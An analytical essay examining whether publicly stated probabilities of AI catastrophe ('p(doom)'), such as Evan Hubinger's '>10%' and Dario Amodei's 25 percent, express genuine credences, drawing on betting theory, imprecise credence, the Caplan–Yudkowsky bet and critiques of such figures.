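# Whether casually stated percentages of AI catastrophe are credences

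## What has been said, and what is in doubt about it?

In interviews, on stage and in posts, researchers and executives in the AI industry often give a percentage chance that AI will end in catastrophe. This figure is usually called p(doom), and the values people give range from almost zero to almost 100 percent. Listeners tend to take it as a report of what the speaker believes. It may be that, or it may be something looser than a settled degree of belief, and the difference matters to anyone who wants to quote the figure, compare it with someone else's or draw a conclusion from it.

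These figures reached a mass audience through an exchange on 8 September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before 2030 or so. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied that evening, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and then, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, that is, for getting AI far more capable than any human to pursue what its makers intend. In a follow-up post, which appears in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he said that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about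 superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

He gave a lower bound, which is consistent with a credence of 12 percent or 60 percent. He was also stating his own view, and the Financial Express article *'AI could kill all humans'* rightly warned readers not to treat the number as Anthropic's official one.

Within days, other people's accounts had changed Hubinger's claim. The headline of Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026) omits "more than", and the page's summary adds a proviso about proper safeguards that is not in Hubinger's post. *'Gambling with our lives'*, a CNN wire report by Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, gives his estimate as "under 10%", the reverse of what he said. The summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026)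 gives the period as "this decade", while the article correctly gives it as the next ten years. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026) quoted the post accurately but then moved the deadline to 2030.

### How people heard it

Many people outside the labs understood the posts as a safety warning. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about 48 hours. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reported that Coxon's post had more than 100 million views, compared with 6.1 million for a very similar resignation post by Jan Leike of OpenAI in 2024. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* explains the shock by comparing it to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The computer scientist Cal Newport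 took the posts entirely at face value in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, reading them as an admission that a company is building what its own staff regard as a weapon of mass destruction.

The size of the audience is not evidence for the claim, though. Lichtenberg makes this point using Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible simply because people keep encountering it. A cascade can amplify a true warning or a false one, and it isn't evidence of what Hubinger had in mind when he typed the number.

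Others suspect that talk of AI catastrophe serves a commercial purpose. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the UN, told the BBC that part of it might be "PR and marketing", since Anthropic and OpenAI were both moving toward stock market listings. The L.A. Times reports a different suspicion, that the largest companies talk up the danger to attract regulation that keeps newcomers out.

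Some incentives point the other way. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* says the post might complicate Anthropic's share offering. *„Шансът ИИ да убие хората е над 10%“*, from the Bulgarian site Vesti.bg, reports that Hall herself urged investors to keep away from a company with such values. *Anthropic-chefen*, in the Swedish business paper Dagens PS, takes Hall's objection seriously but notes that the number came from the man whose job is to solve the problem, and that he framed it as a failure, which seems unlikely to help sell a product.

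Coxon had already written, "This is not a marketing stunt," and claimed that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press while voicing more fear in private. If so, the percentages they give publicly are lower than their real estimates. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, gave this some support, writing that senior employees are generally more worried than junior ones. Both men are describing colleagues' private views, which outsiders cannot check.

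Axios also explained that inside a lab, a 10 percent p(doom) can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology". If the post is read that way, the Boeing comparison misleads, because an aircraft engineer's one in ten would rest on failure rates and test flights, while the AI researcher's would mean roughly that nobody can rule out catastrophe and nobody should feel comfortable about it. Hubinger's wording doesn't settle whether this reading is right. "Earnestly believe" and "I personally think" express belief, but people also use such phrases for rough impressions.

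### The term p(doom)

In probability theory, P(A) means the probability of an event A. Tim Tyler, a programmer, was apparently the first to write "P(doom)", in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. For more than a decade the expression remained insiders' shorthand, and partly a dark joke. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent scientists began to warn the public, and by December the New York Times was calling it a "morbid new statistic".

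Several well-known people now have a publicly quoted p(doom). Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, puts his at 10 to 20 percent, Elon Musk at around 20, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at up to 25, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind says only that his is "above zero". They may not be answering the same question. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people use "doom" for literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Hubinger was unusually specific, naming both an outcome (all humans dead) and a period (ten years).

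### What can lie behind a percentage

Suppose a friend answers a dinner invitation with "I'm 80 percent sure I'll come". The 80 percent is a stated figure, which is the number or range a person utters, whatever their reason for saying it. It may express a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a definite proposition, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If her credence that she will come is 0.8, she is four times as confident that she will come as that she won't. The figure others hear is at best evidence of her credence, which is a state of mind.

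Her belief may be less precise than the number. She might reject 30 percent as too low and 99 percent as too high, but have no reason to prefer 80 to 65 or 90. Philosophers call this an imprecise credence, a belief that a range or set of probabilities represents better than any single number.

Or perhaps she had never thought about Friday in percentages until the host asked how sure she was. She thinks of the babysitter, an early meeting on Saturday and how often she has cancelled lately, and says 80. That is a constructed judgement, an answer formed when the question is asked rather than a report of a belief already held. It need not be careless, and it may be a good guide to whether she turns up.

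A percentage for AI catastrophe leaves at least as much room. It could be any of the following.

1. A report of a credence already held. The speaker had a degree of belief before the occasion arose, and the figure states it. Hubinger works on this very problem among people who have discussed p(doom) for years, so he may well have had a number ready.
2. An estimate constructed on the spot. An interviewer asks, the speaker runs through whatever considerations come to mind, and a number results. Nobody seems to have asked Hubinger for one, which makes this less natural in his case than in a podcast guest's, although Coxon's post did prompt him.
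3. A label for a very wide range. The speaker's opinion covers everything from, say, 2 to 50 percent, and "10 percent" is a convenient tag for it. The remark about shorthand for enormous uncertainty belongs here.
4. A vague phrase in digits. "Ten percent" does the work of "a real risk", and the speaker would have been as content with 15, or with the words. The slide from phrase to digits can also happen in the retelling. In Christiano's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), a set of lectures by a prominent alignment researcher, the written summary gives his chance of an AI takeover, if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can, as "something like a coin flip". The host's introduction has "perhaps as high as 50%". A loose phrase has become a number, and the number has become a ceiling.
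5. A figure relayed from others. The speaker passes on a number that circulates among colleagues, or agrees to one that somebody else proposes. When BBC Newsnight put 10 percent within a decade to Hinton, he replied, as IBTimes Australia reports in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, that it "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", and also that nobody knows how to estimate it.

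These accounts can overlap. A number made up on the spot may summarise a wide range, and a speaker may start by repeating a colleague's number and come to hold it after some thought. There is also no reason to expect one account to fit every speaker, or even the same speaker on two occasions.

Whether a stated percentage is a credence or only an expression of worry can be tested, because the two interpretations lead to different expectations. Someone who reports a settled credence should give about the same answer next month if nothing relevant has happened, and the same answer to a differently worded question about the same event. Their answers should also be consistent across time periods, since the probability of extinction within five years cannot exceed the probability within ten. Someone who uses "more than 10 percent" to mean "seriously worrying" might well give the same figure for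 five years, ten years and a century.

### Credence, sincerity and good grounds

In much of the September quarrel, people misunderstood each other because they didn't distinguish between whether the figure was a credence, whether the speaker was sincere, and whether evidence and reasoning supported a number of about that size.

Jake Gold, a software engineer, answers yes to the first question and no to the last. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), he grants that the numbers are "subjective credences built mostly from priors and judgment" (priors are what a person believed before seeing the evidence at hand). But he objects that no data, model or observation supports them. Epidemiologists in the COVID debates had populations to study, earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biology, and he sees nothing comparable for extinction by AI. Hubinger's post did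 little to meet this kind of objection because, as GDN Online reported, he did not explain how AI would wipe people out.

Shendruk makes a similar case but infers too much from it. She contrasts p(doom) with rain forecasts and air-crash statistics, calls it "a hunch with a percent sign", and concludes that the prediction is meaningless. The contrast is fair, but a hunch is a kind of belief, and a poorly supported belief still has content. If Hubinger has a hunch of a certain strength that everyone will be dead by 2036, his figure may be an accurate report of a badly grounded credence.

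Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, raises a different objection in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, which is that scientific claims have to be open to proof or disproof. Hubinger's figure does badly by that standard. Someone who puts the risk at 12 percent gives humanity an 88 percent chance of surviving the decade, so survival would be only weak evidence against the estimate, and if humanity didn't survive, nobody would be left to check it. This seriously limits how anyone could test the number, but it doesn't show that the number expresses no belief.

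A sincere claim may also lack good grounds. Goedecke argues in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that people in this circle have described the same fear for two decades, since AI was science fiction and there were no shares to sell, and that they have earned the right to be treated as sincere. He also admits that the claim strikes him as "too silly to credit". Newport, in a very different tone, also takes the Anthropic researchers to mean what they wrote, but does not believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own.

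A figure can also be sincere without being a credence. Two researchers who both understand "10 percent" as "nobody knows, and that's not reassuring" deceive no one when they use it with each other, even if neither has a degree of belief near 0.1. A member of the public who overhears them may be misled, though neither has lied. Conversely, if an executive of the kind Coxon describes privately puts the chance at 30 percent and says 10 on stage because it sounds more sensible, she has a credence but has not stated it. A newsreader can also announce a 70 percent chance of rain, based on a weather service's data, while privately certain that it will stay dry.

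The charge of marketing proves less than its critics think, because even a proven motive would not show what the speaker meant by the number. A company may profit from a warning that its employees believe, and a speaker may choose when to state her real opinion. A critic has to say what Hubinger was asserting when he wrote ">10%" before she can call it a lie or a mistake.

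## What would make a stated percentage a credence?

Nobody can directly observe a speaker's degree of belief. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, writing in the 1920s, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, a few years later, independently proposed inferring it from the bets a person would accept.

*Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference* (Rabinowicz and Eriksson, 2014) sets out the betting interpretation of credence. A bet on a proposition A has a price C, which the bettor pays, and a stake S, which she collects if A is true. The bet is fair for her if she would either buy or sell it at that price. Her degree of belief in A is then her betting rate, C divided by S. Suppose the dinner guest who was 80 percent sure of coming would buy or sell, for $8, a ticket that pays $10 if she turns up. Her credence is 0.8. She has to be willing to do both, because buying the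 ticket for $2 would only show that her credence is at least 0.2.

Ramsey (1931), in *Truth and probability*, understood degrees of belief as dispositions to act, which an observer can measure by the wagers a person takes. He didn't want to depend on money, since a dollar matters more to some people than to others. So he began with "ethically neutral" propositions, whose truth the person doesn't care about in itself, and used her choices between bets on them to build a scale of how much she values various outcomes. With that scale he could infer her degrees of belief from her other choices.

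He also saw that someone whose degrees of belief are inconsistent can be made to lose money whatever happens. If the guest's betting rate is 0.8 for coming and 0.3 for staying at home, a host can sell her a $10 ticket on coming for $8 and one on staying at home for $3. She has paid $11, exactly one ticket pays out, and she is $1 poorer whatever she does on Friday. If her rates were 0.6 and 0.3, the host would buy both tickets from her for $9 and collect $10. She is safe from a guaranteed loss only if her rates add up to 1. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

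The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls the hypothesis that rational degrees of belief obey the mathematical rules of probability "probabilism", and it treats the Dutch book theorem separately from the argument that people build on it. The distinction matters because the theorem is about betting rates, and it applies to beliefs only if betting rates are beliefs or follow them closely.

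The rate at which a person will bet often doesn't match her confidence. A guest who holds a ticket worth $1,000 if she comes to dinner will come. Eriksson and Rabinowicz generalise from such cases in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*. A person's confidence in A can differ from her confidence that A would be true if she bet on it, and her betting rate reflects the second. Ramsey had already noticed that offering a bet may change the opinion it is meant to measure.

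Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek examine attempts to reduce degrees of belief to bets, to measure them by bets, and to define them through preferences more broadly, and conclude that all of them fail. They imagine a monk who has beliefs of various strengths but no preferences. They recommend treating degree of belief as a basic concept, justified because we need it for the best theory of rational belief and decision.

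Many philosophers take a position between these two, on which a credence is whatever state plays a certain role in a person's thinking. It rises and falls with evidence, affects her other conclusions and how surprised she is, and guides her choices together with her wishes. A bet is then ordinarily good evidence of a credence, but it can mislead, as a thermometer does when someone holds it over a candle. On this view, Hubinger's ">10%" could state a credence even if he never bets on anything.

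### A bet on the end of the world

Two people have bet on AI doom, and their bet shows how little such a bet can measure. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than two decades. In return, Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030 (full terms in Caplan 2017). The optimist has to pay first because the pessimist could not collect after the world ended.

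The terms are unusually clear. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. He also wins if someone deliberately ends the world with an AI that does exactly what it is told, but not if someone merely builds an AI and releases it.

To see what the price implies, let p be Yudkowsky's credence that he will never have to repay because AI has ended the world, and let r be the yearly interest rate after inflation. He gets $100 now. Over 13 years, the expected cost of repayment in today's money is (1 − p) × 200 / (1 + r)^13 dollars. Setting this equal to 100 gives the break-even credence:

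p = 1 − (1 + r)^13 / 2

At zero real interest, p is 50 percent. At 2 percent, (1.02)^13 is about 1.29 and p falls to 35 percent. At 5 percent p is 6 percent, and at 5.5 percent roughly zero. So nobody can infer Yudkowsky's credence from the bet without knowing the interest rate he could otherwise have borrowed at. Someone who can borrow only at 10 percent above inflation should take Caplan's money even if he is certain that the world will survive, because $200 in 2030 costs him about $58 today.

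Caplan says he thinks of the bet mainly as a wager that real interest rates will stay below 5.5 percent. In the comments, the economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, and another reader thought the biggest question was whether both parties would remember to settle in 2030. The risk of not being repaid also affects the price, because a lender who sees a 10 percent chance of never getting his money back will want the same terms whether he is worried about default or catastrophe.

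Yudkowsky's own comment makes the bet even harder to interpret. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one on a Go match and one on the US election, while Caplan kept winning his. He joked that he wanted to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning ability" by getting him to bet on the world's survival, and said the bet did not necessarily come from "a strong epistemic stance". One reader guessed that he was half serious and regarded $100 as cheap insurance, in case Caplan's luck influenced events. If so, the bet is an example of the interference problem, because Yudkowsky would think doom slightly less likely once the bet existed.

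The betting interpretation has a deeper difficulty with extinction. It requires a price at which the person would both buy and sell. But a ticket that pays $100 if everyone dies is worthless to a buyer who understands it, and anyone can sell such tickets for a dollar without ever paying out, so no price is fair, whatever the two parties believe. Paying in advance makes a trade possible, but it turns the bet into a loan, so the price also depends on interest, the risk of default and the need for cash. A bigger stake would show that both sides were serious, but it would also make these other factors matter more. Caplan's later post *Another End-of-the-World Bet* reports a second wager on the same terms, $250 against $500, which has the same flaw.

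A reader of the 2017 post described an older bet with Yudkowsky that partly avoids this problem, because the prize would be paid while people are alive to spend it. The reader paid him $10 in 2008 and will receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody creates unaligned superintelligent AI and the world is not destroyed. Leaving interest aside, Yudkowsky should expect to gain if he thinks that combination is less than 1 percent likely. But he could think so because he expects such an AI to kill everyone or because he doubts that anyone will build it, so we can't infer his p(doom) from this bet either.

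### Whether there is a number to report

The theories so far assume that people have degrees of belief precise enough to express as numbers. The philosopher Richard Holton doubts this. On his account, people mostly either believe something outright or keep several possibilities open, and human minds can't hold a precise credence for every proposition and revise them all with each new piece of evidence. If he is right, a podcast guest may take the possibility of AI doom very seriously without having a numerical credence to report.

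Isaac Levi and James Joyce defended a middle ground, imprecise credence. Joyce compares the set of probabilities that represents a person's opinion to a committee, and the person definitely believes only what all the members agree on. If the members' figures for AI catastrophe run from 2 to 50 percent, she believes the probability is above 1 percent and below 60, but has no settled view on whether it is above 10. The main attraction is that she doesn't have to pretend to be precise when her evidence is thin. "More than 10 percent" can also be an exact report of an imprecise credence if every member's figure is above 10, but it would be wrong for someone whose range starts at 2.

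Adam Elga objects that imprecise credences permit bad decisions. Suppose someone is offered a bet that loses $10 if a certain event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't, and immediately afterwards a bet with the outcomes reversed. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Yet a person whose credence ranges from 10 to 80 percent seems free to refuse both, since each bet has a negative expected value at some probabilities in that range. This may show that an ideally rational agent would have sharp credences, but it doesn't show that people have them.

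A wide range also makes it unclear which number to state. Suppose a researcher gives 90 percent weight to a picture of AI on which the risk is 0.1 percent, and 10 percent weight to a picture on which it is 60 percent. Her overall probability is the weighted average, 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 60, or about 6 percent. But she thinks the first picture is probably right, and she might well answer 0.1 percent if an interviewer asked what she really thinks. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make the related point that scoring rules, which reward forecasters for accuracy, push someone with a range toward its mean, while what we intuitively call her true belief may be closer to the median.

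The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Paul Slovic, who worked mainly on values and preferences, argued that people asked about something unfamiliar often construct their answers, which then depend partly on the question's wording and format. The same probably happens when people are asked for the probability of an event nobody has experienced. But a constructed figure can still be a credence. Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 also constructs her answer, and then believes it. Her answer also doesn't depend on how the question is put, since she gets 408 each time, whichever number comes first.

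Yudkowsky has asked people to stop using p(doom), for reasons reproduced in the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*. He says most people lack "the elementary training in calibration and prediction markets" needed to express the number meaningfully. A calibrated forecaster's 20 percent predictions come true about 20 percent of the time. He also says that the intuitions behind the number are rough log-odds, and that forcing them into a percentage may do violence to one's own mind.

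On a log-odds scale, equal steps multiply the odds by the same factor. A credence of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9, and 1 percent means odds of 1 to 99, so the step down from 10 to 1 percent divides the odds by 11. An equal step up from 10 percent leads to about 55 percent. Someone whose feeling is accurate to within one such step could therefore say anything from 1 to 55 percent, a range much wider than the differences between Hinton's, Musk's and Amodei's figures.

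That is a strong reason to distrust the digits, but not a reason to deny the belief behind them.

 

An untrained speaker may have a credence but translate it badly into a percentage, just as a traveller can feel that one suitcase is heavier than another and still be far off when she guesses the weight in kilograms. But if the speaker would have said 3% or 30% as readily as 10%, her listeners learn very little from the number. Training would help only up to a point, because people learn calibration by checking their estimates against outcomes, which they can't do for AI catastrophe.

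Commenters under the post disagreed about how much the numbers help. One argued that anyone who states several probabilities can check them against each other, which is hard to do with words. Another was wary of turning to numbers too quickly and doubted that they add much clarity, since a figure summarises his thinking but conveys little about how he reached it. The post recommends giving a range no narrower than the speaker can credibly defend. It also quotes the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda, who declined to give an interviewer his figure because he was "not particularly confident" in it and thought that asking for off-the-cuff numbers makes them seem more important than they are. His reply suggests that he had a number but didn't think it worth sharing.

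### What a speaker does by giving a percentage

Asserting a probability is different from having a credence. The philosopher Seth Yalcin argues that a speaker who calls something probable expresses her state of confidence and invites her listeners to share it, but does not describe it. On this view, "There's a 10 percent chance that AI kills us all" does not mean "My credence is 0.1". Yalcin points out that "Suppose she is coming to dinner and I think she probably isn't" makes sense, while "Suppose she is coming to dinner and she probably isn't" sounds like a contradiction. If "probably" described the speaker's mind, the two should be equally easy to imagine.

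Sarah Moss holds that people can assert, believe and even know probabilistic contents. On her account, the content of "more than 10 percent" is the set of all probability distributions that give the event more than 0.1. Because a speaker can know such a content, a listener is entitled to ask how she knows it.

A stated percentage can report the speaker's own opinion or offer an opinion for others to adopt, which helps explain why people argue past each other about doom figures. Hubinger's "I personally think it is >10%" leans toward self-report. A critic who answers "No, it's below 1 percent" is declining to adopt his opinion, not accusing him of misdescribing his own mind. A headline that gives a 10 percent chance of extinction omits the "I think" and presents the opinion for everyone to adopt, which makes the need for grounds more pressing. A speaker can also offer others a figure without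 holding it herself, as a newsreader does with the weather forecast.

### Can a credence be groundless?

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make the most developed criticism of these figures. They reposted their essay in 2026 because they found the new estimates no more rigorous than the old ones. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that none of them works for AI catastrophe.

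A forecaster can estimate a probability by counting past cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. There isn't a good reference class for extinction by AI. People have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, considers extrapolating from deaths that AI has already caused. There are too few for a trend, and any trend would describe present systems, not the future ones that people worry about.

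Or she can calculate from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, though it has never happened, because they have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to large ones, and can use physics to estimate how big an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. No comparable model exists for the development and governance of AI, which are not a physical system of that kind.

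That leaves her own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers". They use a thought experiment to show why a good track record can't lend such a judgement weight here, as it normally would to some degree. Imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and a second who also knows them but never goes below 1 percent, so she reports a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. If the two answer different sets of questions, it takes on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart with a logarithmic scoring rule and a trillion with the Brier score, another common rule. If both answer the same questions, the same kind of calculation gives roughly a hundred thousand, still far more than any forecaster's record contains.

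This is a powerful argument about policy. A government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and "a well-informed person feels about 10 percent worried" is hardly one. But the argument concerns whether anyone should rely on the number, and Narayanan and Kapoor mostly grant that the number expresses a belief. They also suggest, in passing, that a high p(doom) has become a way to signal identity and commitment in the AI safety community. If a speaker gives her figure for that reason, it may not be a credence at all. They offer this suggestion as an observation, without evidence about particular speakers.

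The usual reply is that an ungrounded credence is still a credence. Scott Alexander makes this case in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite, saying that they largely agree with him on the principle. He considers the chance of heads for a fair coin, for a coin biased in an unknown direction, and for an unidentified process with two outcomes, one of which a stranger has labelled heads. The answer is 50 percent each time, although we know a great deal about the fair coin and almost nothing about the unidentified process. He argues that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, and that anyone who wants to know how much thought went into it can ask.

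Alexander also thinks numbers communicate better than words. An engineer who says a Mars landing by 2050 is "very unlikely" leaves open whether she means 5 percent or close to impossible, and space agencies would plan differently in the two cases. He points to forecasters whose estimate of 17 percent for a political event is more accurate than 20 percent would be. He admits people hold opinions about AI more lightly, but believes a probability is still the best way to express them.

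He establishes that a person can have a degree of belief about a unique event, and that she isn't claiming expertise merely by stating it. But the success of political forecasters doesn't carry over to predictions of doom, because political forecasters find out whether they were right and learn from it. His remark that someone with zero knowledge should say 50 percent is also questionable, because the answer depends on how she divides up the possibilities. If she considers only survival and extinction by AI, each gets a half, but if she adds extinction by some other cause, each gets a third. He rightly adds that nobody has zero knowledge, since we know that most technologies don't destroy the world.

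One of Alexander's own examples supports the opposing view. A person asked about something she has never considered says, "I don't know, seems unlikely, maybe 1%", and Alexander comments that she is claiming no more than if she had said, "I don't know, seems unlikely". If so, her 1 percent is no more precise than that phrase, and a listener who compares it with someone else's 3 percent is reading too much into it.

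A more technical argument is that unprecedented catastrophes have no "canonical" probability, meaning one that all reasonable scientific frameworks would agree on given the evidence. This could be true even if people reason by Bayes' rule, which multiplies a person's starting odds by the likelihood ratio, or how much more probable the evidence is if the event is coming than if it isn't. Suppose two astronomers start at 50 percent and 1 percent for an asteroid strike. If they then measure an orbit that is 10,000 times more probable given a coming strike, both end up at 99 percent or above. Two AI researchers might start from the same figures for an AI catastrophe. But if one theory predicts doom and another predicts safety, and both predict the same progress in AI up to that point, each year of observations has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so the researchers stay at 50 percent and 1 percent.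 Some news may even drive them further apart, because its meaning depends on the theory used to interpret it.

The second part of the argument is about the event itself. Some definitions of existential catastrophe involve the "permanent" loss of humanity's potential, and no one can prove from a finite stretch of history that a loss is permanent. Anyone computing the probability therefore has to choose a cut-off, and people who choose different cut-offs will compute the probabilities of different events.

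Critics answer that the two theories never match so perfectly. Arguments about doom rest on claims about algorithms, economics and politics, and ordinary evidence bears on all of these. That seems right in principle, but it is unclear how much it helps in practice. Even if the argument they are answering succeeds completely, it rules out only a probability that everyone ought to accept. A person may still have a credence of 0.1 in an event that has no such probability. This would not have troubled de Finetti, who thought that no probability exists outside somebody's opinion.

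### Four tests

A person can have a credence without having good grounds for it or betting on it. But the role a credence plays in a person's thinking suggests four tests for whether a stated percentage is one. An observer can apply them by asking the speaker questions, without studying how she lives or spends her money.

A credence must be about a definite proposition. A speaker who says 10 percent should be able to say what would have to happen, and by when, for the proposition to be true. She doesn't need a contract as detailed as Caplan's, but she should be able to say whether an event would count if a remnant of humanity survived it. If she can't, she doesn't yet have a proposition to believe to degree 0.1. Her figure may blend several credences about different events, or it may express a general mood about AI.

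The figure should also be consistent across different wordings of the question. Someone who gives extinction a 10 percent chance should give survival about 90 percent and agree that the risk is about one in ten. A shift from 10 to 13 percent matters little, since an imprecise credence can be expected to vary that much. If she says 10 percent in an interview and one in a thousand on a form, her answers depend largely on how she was asked, and neither expresses a belief she already held, though she may still firmly believe that the risk is real.

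Her answers to related questions are also evidence. Suppose she puts the chance of superintelligence within ten years at 30 percent, the chance that it would then kill everyone within the same period at 20 percent, and the chance of extinction by AI without it at nearly zero. Her overall figure should be about 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 percent. If she says 15, her numbers are inconsistent. She may still have credences, because people can hold inconsistent beliefs, and some formal theories of evidence relax the rule that the chances for and against must add up to 100 percent. Her reaction when she notices the inconsistency is more telling, because if she revises a number she is treating the numbers as beliefs, whereas if she doesn't care she probably meant "a worrying amount" each time.

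Finally, a credence should respond to evidence. If each of Alexander's coins is tossed three times and lands heads every time, the chance of another head is still 50 percent for the coin known to be fair. For the coin of unknown bias, it rises to 80 percent, if every degree of bias seemed equally likely beforehand. The estimates now differ because the original 50 percent rested on different beliefs about each coin. Likewise, suppose a researcher puts the chance of doom at 10 percent, then learns something that is three times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. The researcher's odds should rise from 1:9 to 3:9, or 25 percent.

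If a speaker's figure never changes, it might be what Yudkowsky calls "some sort of weird astrological sign", a badge of which camp she belongs to. But she may also think, like those who deny that doom has a canonical probability, that nothing she has seen so far favors one theory over another. One can find out by asking her in advance what would raise or lower her figure. If she can name nothing, the number isn't functioning as a belief.

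Three of these tests require at least two answers from the same person. A post or podcast usually contains only one, so an observer with no other source has to rely on how the question came up and what else the speaker said about her number.

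## How did the figures come to be stated, and what do the speakers say about them?

At a Fortune conference in Utah in July 2023, the journalist Jeremy Kahn asked Dario Amodei about existential risk, and later asked whether he was ultimately an optimist or a pessimist about AI. Amodei's answer included a percentage, though nobody had asked for one. According to Oreskovic (2023), in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*, he guessed that AI would turn out "really well" but put the risk that it would "go wrong" at "maybe 10% or 20%".

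The speaker who said "maybe 10% or 20%" gave two numbers, one double the other, without choosing between them. People talk like that when they are working something out aloud, but someone with an imprecise credence of roughly 10% to 20% could have said the same thing.

His range later widened a little. A June 2025 column, Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, reports that he has said 10 to 25 percent on the record, but doesn't give the occasion. He was on stage again on 17 September 2025, at an Axios summit in Washington, and this time the interviewer, Axios' chief executive Jim VandeHei, asked for his p(doom). "I really hate that term," Amodei replied, and then gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well". Axios' *Amodei on AI* adds that he had used 25 percent before. After Hubinger's post a year later, one Axios article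 gave Amodei's figure as 25 percent and another the same week gave it as 10 to 25.

Amodei could have given all of these answers if his credence in a very bad outcome had stayed at about 0.2. But he could also have given them by remembering what he said last time, so their consistency is weak evidence of a stable credence. He also has a reason not to change his figure, because a chief executive who goes from 15 to 30 percent makes headlines, and one who goes from 25 to 10 has to explain what reassured him.

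Twenty-six months passed between the two stage appearances, and AI systems improved enormously in that time. That improvement was the most conspicuous news of the period, but a real credence need not have changed in response, because Amodei had been expecting it. As Oreskovic notes, he co-founded Anthropic on the principle that language models become far more capable with more computing power.

Other people's figures have changed a lot. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his p(doom) was above 80 percent, up from about 20 percent two years earlier. His statement appears in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that Yudkowsky co-wrote. Hendrycks' figure at least seems to respond to events.

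Amodei's 25 and 75 percent are also odd because they add up to 100, which leaves no room for a future that is merely disappointing. Perhaps he thinks AI will turn out either very well or very badly. Perhaps "really, really badly" covers every outcome that isn't very good, in which case the 25 percent refers to something much broader than extinction. Or he may have just wanted a neat pair of phrases. His 2023 answer similarly contrasted "really well" with "go wrong", which suggests that he reuses a stock sentence with a number in it.

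A remembered reply can still report a belief, as when someone gives her height as 170 centimetres without measuring herself again. But Amodei doesn't give the steps behind any of these answers. Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, gave some of his. He said in 2023 that he "got around, like, 20 percent". His steps included a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within a decade and a more than 50 percent chance that AI or its users would then turn it against humanity on a large scale. Those two multiply to a little over 25 percent, so he must have discounted the result or rounded generously, but a listener can see roughly how he reached the estimate.

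Amodei probably didn't make up his 25 percent figure on the spot. He had it before VandeHei asked, and he objected to the term but not the number. His public statements don't show whether he first reached the figure by thinking about the risk or settled into it by repetition.

### Hinton's two numbers

Hinton has commented on his own figures more than any other speaker has on theirs, and the first was a joke. In a CBS interview published on 25 March 2023, Brook Silva-Braga told him that he could laugh off the next question or decline to answer it, then asked whether they could put a number on the chance of AI "just wiping out humanity". "It's somewhere between, um, naught percent and 100 percent," Hinton said, and laughed. He added that it was "not inconceivable", then said, "That's all I'll say."

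Hinton declined to give an estimate when he put the probability between naught and 100 percent, since every probability lies in that range. News articles quoted his phrase "not inconceivable" without the exchange around it, so a forum user posted the transcript as *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*. The transcriber found little evidence in it of what Hinton believed, and thought he might well take the possibility seriously but not want a specific number on the record. Hinton was still working for Google at the time and left weeks later, saying he wanted to speak openly about the dangers of AI without being restricted by his ties to the company.

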